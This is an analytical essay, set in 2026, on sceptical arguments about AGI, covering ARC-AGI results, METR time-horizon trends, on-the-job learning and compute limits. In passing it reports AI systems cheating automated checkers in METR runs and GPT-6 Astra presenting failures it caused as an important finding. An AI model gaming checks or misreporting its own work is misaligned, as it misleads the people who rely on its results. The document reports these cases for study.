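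Language models have shown a similar weakness. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in arithmetic problems written for schoolchildren, and many models' scores fell. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average, cut scores by up to 65%. A pupil who understood the method would ignore the kiwis' size. The strongest models lost much less than the weakest, as one would expect if training can reduce this weakness.

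It is hard to say what counts as "beyond the training data" for a model trained on most of the public internet. No textbook contained the proofs that AI found in 2026, but each proof may combine familiar techniques in a new way, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. They can test only the reliability part of Marcus's claim.

In 2025 Marcus also argued that recent progress by models that write and run computer programs vindicated his long-standing recommendation to combine neural networks with symbols. This claim has some merit, because a program is a set of explicit rules. But if such systems count as the hybrids he wanted, his older argument against pure neural networks gives little reason to expect their progress to stall.

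### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet objects that AI researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. In a 2019 essay, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he pointed out that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough practice data or hand-written rules. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to learn draughts. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets.

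He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure this. In the first version, a player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power.

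The second version came out in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several interacting rules to defeat programs that simply search through many candidate rules. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. Between two and ten people attempted each one, so *ARC Prize 2025* shows that at least some people can solve each puzzle, but not that a typical person can solve them all.

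The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs, which brings it closer to Chollet's definition.

The table's last column gives the scores that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The early scores for the second and third versions come from a paper by Chollet and colleagues and from Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*.

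| Test | Launched | Early score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026) | 100% |

Each version of the ARC-AGI benchmark stayed hard for AI for less time than the one before. The first was still hard after five years. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model had reached only 37.6% on the second by December 2025. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on it the following July, sixteen months after its launch. GPT-6 reached 99.95% on the third version just over five months after that version launched.

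Part of that last jump came from a change in how the foundation ran the test. In its standard setup, every model uses the same simple interface and carries only its written notes from one request to the next. The alternative setup uses the developer's tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scores 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the alternative.

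The November models' scores show the same gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's tools but 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, while ARC Prize lists it at 97.7%. So Fable is ahead of Astra on the standard setup but slightly behind on ARC Prize's list.

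Chollet accepts help from outside the model if it comes from general settings that any customer can use, but not from software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems right for judging what customers can do with a product, but the standard score is better for judging the model alone. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard setup.

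The foundation had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level of a game, took the median number of actions among those who finished that level. With OpenAI's tools, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It turned each game into a compact set of written rules and used them to plan, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot build models of an unfamiliar world.

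Someone who holds Chollet's 2019 view can reasonably reply that counting actions within a game leaves out everything the model went through in training, possibly including thousands of similar games. So OpenAI may have produced this skill through extensive training too. ARC Prize keeps the test games hidden so that developers can't train on them, but they can still train on similar ones. For someone forecasting AGI, though, the amount of training may not matter much. If companies can train models to pick up new games quickly, they may be able to train them to pick up new jobs. But the games are poor evidence about jobs because they have fixed rules and a definite end, which ARC Prize gives as a reason not to call the model AGI.

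### Bodies and robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, has argued since the 1980s that intelligence grows out of sensing and acting in the world. The proofs that AI systems without bodies produced in 2026 count against the strongest version of this idea, since they were among the most admired intellectual work of the year.

His more recent argument is narrower and has held up better. Several companies hope to teach humanoid robots manual skills by training them on videos of people at work. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objected that a video doesn't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people constantly use them to adjust their grip. Speech and image recognition advanced rapidly after engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and light in a useful form. Nobody has done the same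 for touch. Brooks expects robots in everyday use to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

However, robots might not need human-like touch. They can practise in simulation or learn from people who operate them remotely, and some tasks need little force control. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Erdil's timelines are not extreme, as his median for full automation is 2040. If robots can fold laundry this well, that will count against Brooks, though folding a shirt is a much easier test of touch than fitting a small electrical connector.

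If Brooks is right, there is reason to expect that the full automation of labour will come late, but not that AGI will, since AGI as usually defined doesn't require physical abilities.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made an influential argument in June 2025 that language models are held back by their inability to learn on the job. He had spent many hours trying to get them to help with his work, and found that they did many tasks passably but never got better at them. A human assistant is useful largely because she learns what her employer wants, notices her own mistakes and improves over months, whereas a model starts each session with the same weights. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, a method that would teach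 nobody to play, however good the notes. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

Developers have made the notes much better since then. Agents keep files about a project, search them later and condense long histories to fit into the context. The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups suggests that such memory makes a large difference. But a game is short, while an employee may need to remember months later why a client was upset. Companies could also retrain a model on its own experience at work, but this could damage its other abilities or mix up customers' private data.

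*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test at the research group Epoch AI that suggests Patel identified a real weakness. Staff gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers produced a clean one. The model had all the information it needed, so better storage alone would not have fixed the problem.

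### Proofs and simple mistakes

The mathematical results are the most impressive evidence that language models do more than repeat what they have read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth external force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Computers have checked both proofs and ruled out errors that their length could have hidden.

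Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a finished proof. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the checker will find it. Agents that share ideas aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how an unreliable system can solve a very hard problem. By contrast, a person who asks an assistant to book twenty flights needs every booking to be right. At 97% reliability per booking, the chance that all twenty are right is only 54%.

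Google researchers measured this second kind of reliability in November (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, those five averaged 85.8%.

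These figures exaggerate how often models fail at simple things, because the researchers chose only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. The leading models could also solve every group when given repeated tries, so they lacked consistency more than ability. The exception was vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This is roughly what LeCun would predict, although the models still answered most of the visual questions correctly.

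Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the output by hand against the standard they apply to each other's work. In the October round, Hong and colleagues gave the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 65% on average. They would have rejected or sent back any work that fell short.

Some of the mistakes were poor judgement rather than slips. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, without first looking at a few of the empty answers as a careful researcher would have.

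Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, though they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

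Epoch is a small organisation judging its own kind of work, and the percentages are not a reliable measure of progress towards automation, since the last few points may be the hardest. The test also becomes harder to pass over time, because tasks that models can already do drop out of the score. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

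The results on proofs and office work are compatible, because current methods work extremely well where software can check the answer and developers can generate endless practice problems, but less well where quality is a matter of judgement. Even within office work, performance varies with how clearly someone can define the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, up from 65.7% for its predecessor.

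Language models can produce new knowledge and carry out long chains of reasoning, contrary to some sceptical claims. But sceptics are still right that the models can't yet replace a competent employee. Whether they will be able to depends on how much training on problems with checkable answers improves their judgement on other tasks, and there is little evidence on this.

### How the sceptics have responded

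Patel changed his forecast the most. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030 and thought it might come as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He had watched AI go from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium problem in 2026.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that a lack of on-the-job learning abilities holds models back, and observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but cannot be his video editor. However, he has changed his view of who will fix this. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at, because researchers can measure whether a new idea makes a model better. A system that is narrowly excellent at AI research could then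 discover how to build one that learns as people do.

Even if current methods can't reach AGI, that delays AGI only until people or AI systems find better ones, which weakens every argument of this kind. Methods have already changed since LeCun first presented his formula in 2023, when developers made little use of reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning.

Patel's critics accept much of this but doubt the last step. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, agrees that AI systems are starting to automate proof, but writes that "there is currently very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that companies care more about models that work than about profound theories. His reply is persuasive for improvements to existing methods, but less so if human-like learning needs an idea as new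 as the ones Ord has in mind.

Cindy Wu, another critic, objected that the hard part of AI research is turning a vague goal into a measurement that a system can't cheat. Patel suggested several measurements, including how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. The history of ARC-AGI partly supports Wu's objection, since models have now mastered three such tests and still can't do Epoch's work.

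Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects them to become superhuman engineers within a few years. But in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he argues that faster engineering "will not make our models dramatically different in nature" (Lambert, 2026). *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* argues that measurements of faster AI research can't show whether the resulting systems will be good at anything else, because other fields may need data that researchers can't collect quickly (Tadepalli, 2026).

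Marcus has changed his position less. In Dubai in December he said that current systems still lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He also said that venture capital had narrowed AI research to language models over the past five years, and that a market crash might help by encouraging alternatives. Chollet has similarly complained that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). If they are right that AGI needs a different approach, the success of language models could delay it by drawing people and money away from the alternatives.

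Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, finds the remaining gaps increasingly hard to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls the new model "almost" AGI, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but in his experience simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. His definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

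### Whether human-level AI is impossible

A few researchers go further and argue that learning from data can never produce human-level AI in practice. The most discussed recent example is a theorem that the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published in 2024 in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that a computer could in principle think as people do, but deny that anyone could find the right program by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

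They imagine an engineer who works in ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and draw as many error-free examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves as a person might in new situations. The program only has to do so more often than random guessing would, by a margin that isn't negligible.

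According to the theorem, no efficient method can do this in general unless computers can also efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Almost all computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved efficiently. A method is "efficient" here if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

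The proof builds on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. The problem is to decide, from a set of labelled examples, whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does much better than chance, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. Suppose the engineer had an efficient method for learning human behaviour. She could feed it these examples and test the program it produced on fresh ones. If that program beat chance, a perfect short program must exist; otherwise, none does. She would have solved Hirahara's problem efficiently, so her method almost certainly can't exist.

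Van Rooij and colleagues make assumptions about data and accuracy that favour the engineer, which makes their result look very strong. But they also require her method to work on whatever examples she gets, including the artificial ones in Hirahara's problem. In a reply later in 2024, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected that the proof does not show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as those examples. He argued that anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that learning remains hard for behaviour that fits the definition. They would also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to favour some patterns over others, which can make a particular problem much easier.

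Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. If we replace human behaviour in the proof with the labels people give to photographs, the same reasoning implies that no efficient method can learn to label photographs in general. Yet machines have labelled photographs well for over a decade, because real photographs have many regularities that networks are good at learning. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that nobody has proved human behaviour to be an easy case either, but that would leave open the question they set out to settle.

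The theorem would also have limited scope even if someone repaired it, because it concerns learning to behave like a person from examples of human behaviour. An AI system can meet most definitions of AGI by matching people's results in some other way. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no human solution to imitate.

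## What measured trends in task length show

Many forecasters who expect powerful AI soon rely on a time-horizon graph from the nonprofit METR, which shows the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubling every few months. Extending the trend only requires assuming that developers will keep finding improvements at the same rate, so forecasters don't have to settle the dispute about what current methods lack. If the doubling continued for a few more years, AI systems could complete year-long projects. Sceptics question both the measurements and the inference from long software tasks to powerful AI.

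### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. The shortest tasks involve little more than looking up a fact, while others involve writing a function or training a small AI model. Software checks the results.

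An AI system then attempts each task, usually six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the automatic checker and rescore them where necessary.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number *α* is higher for more capable systems, and *β* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

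OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. On the curve through those two points, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. GPT-5 would succeed about 64% of the time at tasks half as long as its 50% horizon, and 36% of the time at tasks twice as long. The same curve puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

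A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and reliability varies between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

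The people that METR times are also new to each task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

### How fast the horizon has grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure and estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, falling to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

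METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information, reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has already passed Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year, though not her higher guess in March.

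GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes when it came out in March 2023. Reaching 40 hours from there is a 600-fold increase, or just over nine doublings in less than four years, an average of under five months per doubling.

### Extending the trend to a working year

If the horizon is *H*₀ now and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The time needed to reach a target horizon is *d* multiplied by the number of doublings it takes to grow from *H*₀ to the target. Suppose the target is a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considered reliable on its previous set of tasks, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes just under seven doublings. Starting from 40 hours, it has to grow 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings.

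The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation for the 80% horizon. They assume that the 50% horizon is now about 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, or about 14 times as long, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
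|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% horizon) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 40 hours (50% horizon, November 2026) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 7.3 hours (80% horizon, using GPT-5's gap) | 8.1 | 29 months | 57 months |
| 2.9 hours (80% horizon, using Opus 4.6's gap) | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |

Counting from the November update, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028 at the current pace, or in early 2030 at the older one. Requiring 80% success would push the mid-2028 date back by 9 to 14 months. The delay is short because the horizon currently doubles every 3.6 months, which means it grows tenfold in a year.

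The 80% figures are less trustworthy. METR fits one two-parameter curve to all of a system's results, so extra successes on the longest tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains that a system can therefore improve at hard tasks and get a shorter 80% horizon without getting worse at easy ones. This may account for some of the widening gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

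### How uncertain the measurements are

METR's estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which matter most to a forecast. By early 2026 these models could do most of METR's tasks, leaving too few hard ones to distinguish between them. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spanned 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the graph in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update includes much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates.

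Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the previous set, METR had too few valid successes by people, so it used an expert's estimate of how long the task should take. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common for long tasks. The problem will get worse as horizons grow. Having four people attempt a task that takes a working year would require about 8,000 hours of skilled work, and some would probably fail.

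Statistical choices also matter, though less. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the times people took to complete tasks could change the results. METR averages only successful attempts, so it leaves out people who failed and might have needed much longer. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as people ordinarily differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

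The trend is more useful for forecasting than any single horizon. If today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than the measured one, AI reaches a horizon of one working year only about four months later. A 10% longer doubling time adds another two months. A sceptic who expects a delay of many years needs a reason to think that growth will slow down or that the hours on the graph mean something different for long tasks.

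ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time but can't be tested with the published data. If so, an average professional would need longer for those tasks than the graph shows, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR reports, which would make the sceptic's case harder to defend.

### Whether each doubling is equally difficult

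METR's curve assumes that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks is as big a step for an AI system as going from ten-hour tasks to twenty-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and compared the two methods on groups of tasks held out from the fitting.

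Their curve predicted the held-back results better on all 12 of their measures. It was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

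This changes the historical figures more than the current ones. The flat stretch mainly affects systems of GPT-4's era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods give almost the same results for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each system's general ability at the tasks without converting it into hours, and the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's original graph. The steady trend may therefore reflect ability well even where the hours are misleading.

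Their result matters more for extrapolation. The tasks they analysed went up to about 30 hours, and they see no prior reason for longer tasks to follow the same nearly straight line. The 5.6 doublings from a working week to a working year could be unusually hard if long projects require abilities that short ones don't, or unusually easy if a system that can manage a month of work can also manage a year of it. Anyone who extends METR's line to 2028 assumes that neither is true.

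Moss fitted four models of progress to METR's data. All four fit past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about whether the doubling time will stay at 3.6 months, shorten or return to seven months.

A more sweeping objection is that the trend is an artefact of the method. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, argues that once METR assumes its S-shaped curve, any new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to beat the previous best, and developers train on the kinds of tasks it uses. But METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, so if developers had taken three years to produce a model that solved more tasks, the graph would have shown a long flat stretch. The objection about training is stronger, since models could be improving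 much faster at these tasks than at other work.

### Work that software cannot check

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they come with complete instructions and a program can check the answers. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises enthusiasts who share the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that inference, and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

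Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty in some other kinds of work. METR has found exponential growth in time horizons in several fields, at very different absolute levels. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that in METR's tests on understanding videos, the time people needed for a task did little to predict whether AI would succeed. A 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues had a similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks. In such fields, an employer can learn little from a "two-hour horizon" about which two-hour tasks an AI can do.

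Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the gap between tidy and ordinary work is large. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's results. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best system on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

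Those ratios depend on Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours, which he got by converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into time horizons. METR did not measure that figure. If the best 80% horizon on METR's tasks is instead 3 to 7 hours, as in the table above, it is still about 15 to 35 times OpenAI's figure.

Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of employees' requests are impossible or too vague to complete, however short they are. An AI system would then need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon could be a few minutes even if it completed most of the feasible requests.

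A large gap doesn't by itself imply a long wait. If the horizon for ordinary work were 100 times shorter but also doubled every 3.6 months, it would lag about two years behind. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Several years of such slow growth would undermine forecasts based on METR's graph, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

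In its November update, METR also tested judgement directly, with tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

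Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree about it years later. Someone who thinks powerful AI requires this kind of judgement can therefore accept every measurement on METR's graph and still expect powerful AI to be far off.

Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. He said researchers need to do much more work to understand the gap. But models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated the designs of newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models were "clearly below" it. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than usefulness.

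People who trust the trend reply that it has continued despite changes to the tests. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software. The new estimates for 14 models in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the horizon was still doubling at least as fast as before. If progress had depended on a few peculiarities of the original tasks, one of these changes would probably have revealed it.

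This is good evidence that AI systems are getting better at long technical tasks in general, which sceptics who expected an early plateau did not predict. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because the time horizon is still measured mainly on tasks that software can check. METR has only coarse ratings of judgement covering about a year, which is too little data to estimate a doubling time. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Partly for this reason, METR has also studied the pace of research inside a company directly, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

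## The argument from limits on chips, power, data and money

Between 2019 and 2025, the length of the tasks AI systems could complete grew exponentially, and so did the computing power developers used to build them. Many sceptics think the growth in computing power caused most of the progress. They argue that the supply of chips, electricity, text and money cannot keep growing at that pace, so progress will slow before powerful AI arrives. A person can accept this argument and still believe that current methods would reach powerful AI if developers could afford enough computing power.

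### Effective compute

Developers improve models by using more computing power and better algorithms. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

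Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate effective compute to METR's time horizon, *H*, by a power law:

*H* = *k* × (*A* × *C*)^*γ*

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms, and *k* is a constant. They estimate *γ* at about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. Going from 100 hours to 200 takes the same multiple as going from one hour to two, but it needs far more chips because it starts from a much larger number. The horizon can therefore grow exponentially only while effective compute does.

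To check the relationship, they compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in computing power but hardly at all in training method. The relationship held fairly well as computing power rose about 10,000-fold, but the gains shrank somewhat among the largest models. This is modest evidence because it comes from two families of older models and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

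### Erdil's case for several decades

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, made the best-known case that these limits put powerful AI decades away. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year at 2055 to 2060.

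Erdil extrapolates revenue, because no benchmark measures how close AI is to replacing remote workers. He estimates that these workers earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asks when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would have that much revenue. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Since early 2023, however, its annual revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil chooses a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. He bases this on the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

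Erdil says the 30% figure isn't essential because any slowdown would imply a wait of several decades, but a small slowdown need not. Suppose the target is seven doublings away and the first takes a year. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, all seven take about 26 years, but if it falls by 10%, they take just under ten. His conclusion therefore depends on a large slowdown, and one comparison with the internet boom is weak evidence that there will be one.

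Revenue growth at the leading AI developers has sped up since he wrote. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic's growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

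Erdil also doubts that AI workers will be cheap to run. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the online research done by OpenAI's Deep Research. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that human brains are better adapted to. He thinks AI workers would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replaced.

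He assumes a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which gives about 10^25 for everyone alive. Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, so their total would have to grow 2,500-fold to match. If it triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI computing power did in 2025, it will reach 10^25 in early 2032. If spending stopped rising and only the chips improved, by about 1.4-fold a year, it would do so around 2048. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and each factor of ten moves the 2032 date by about two years and the 2048 date by about seven.

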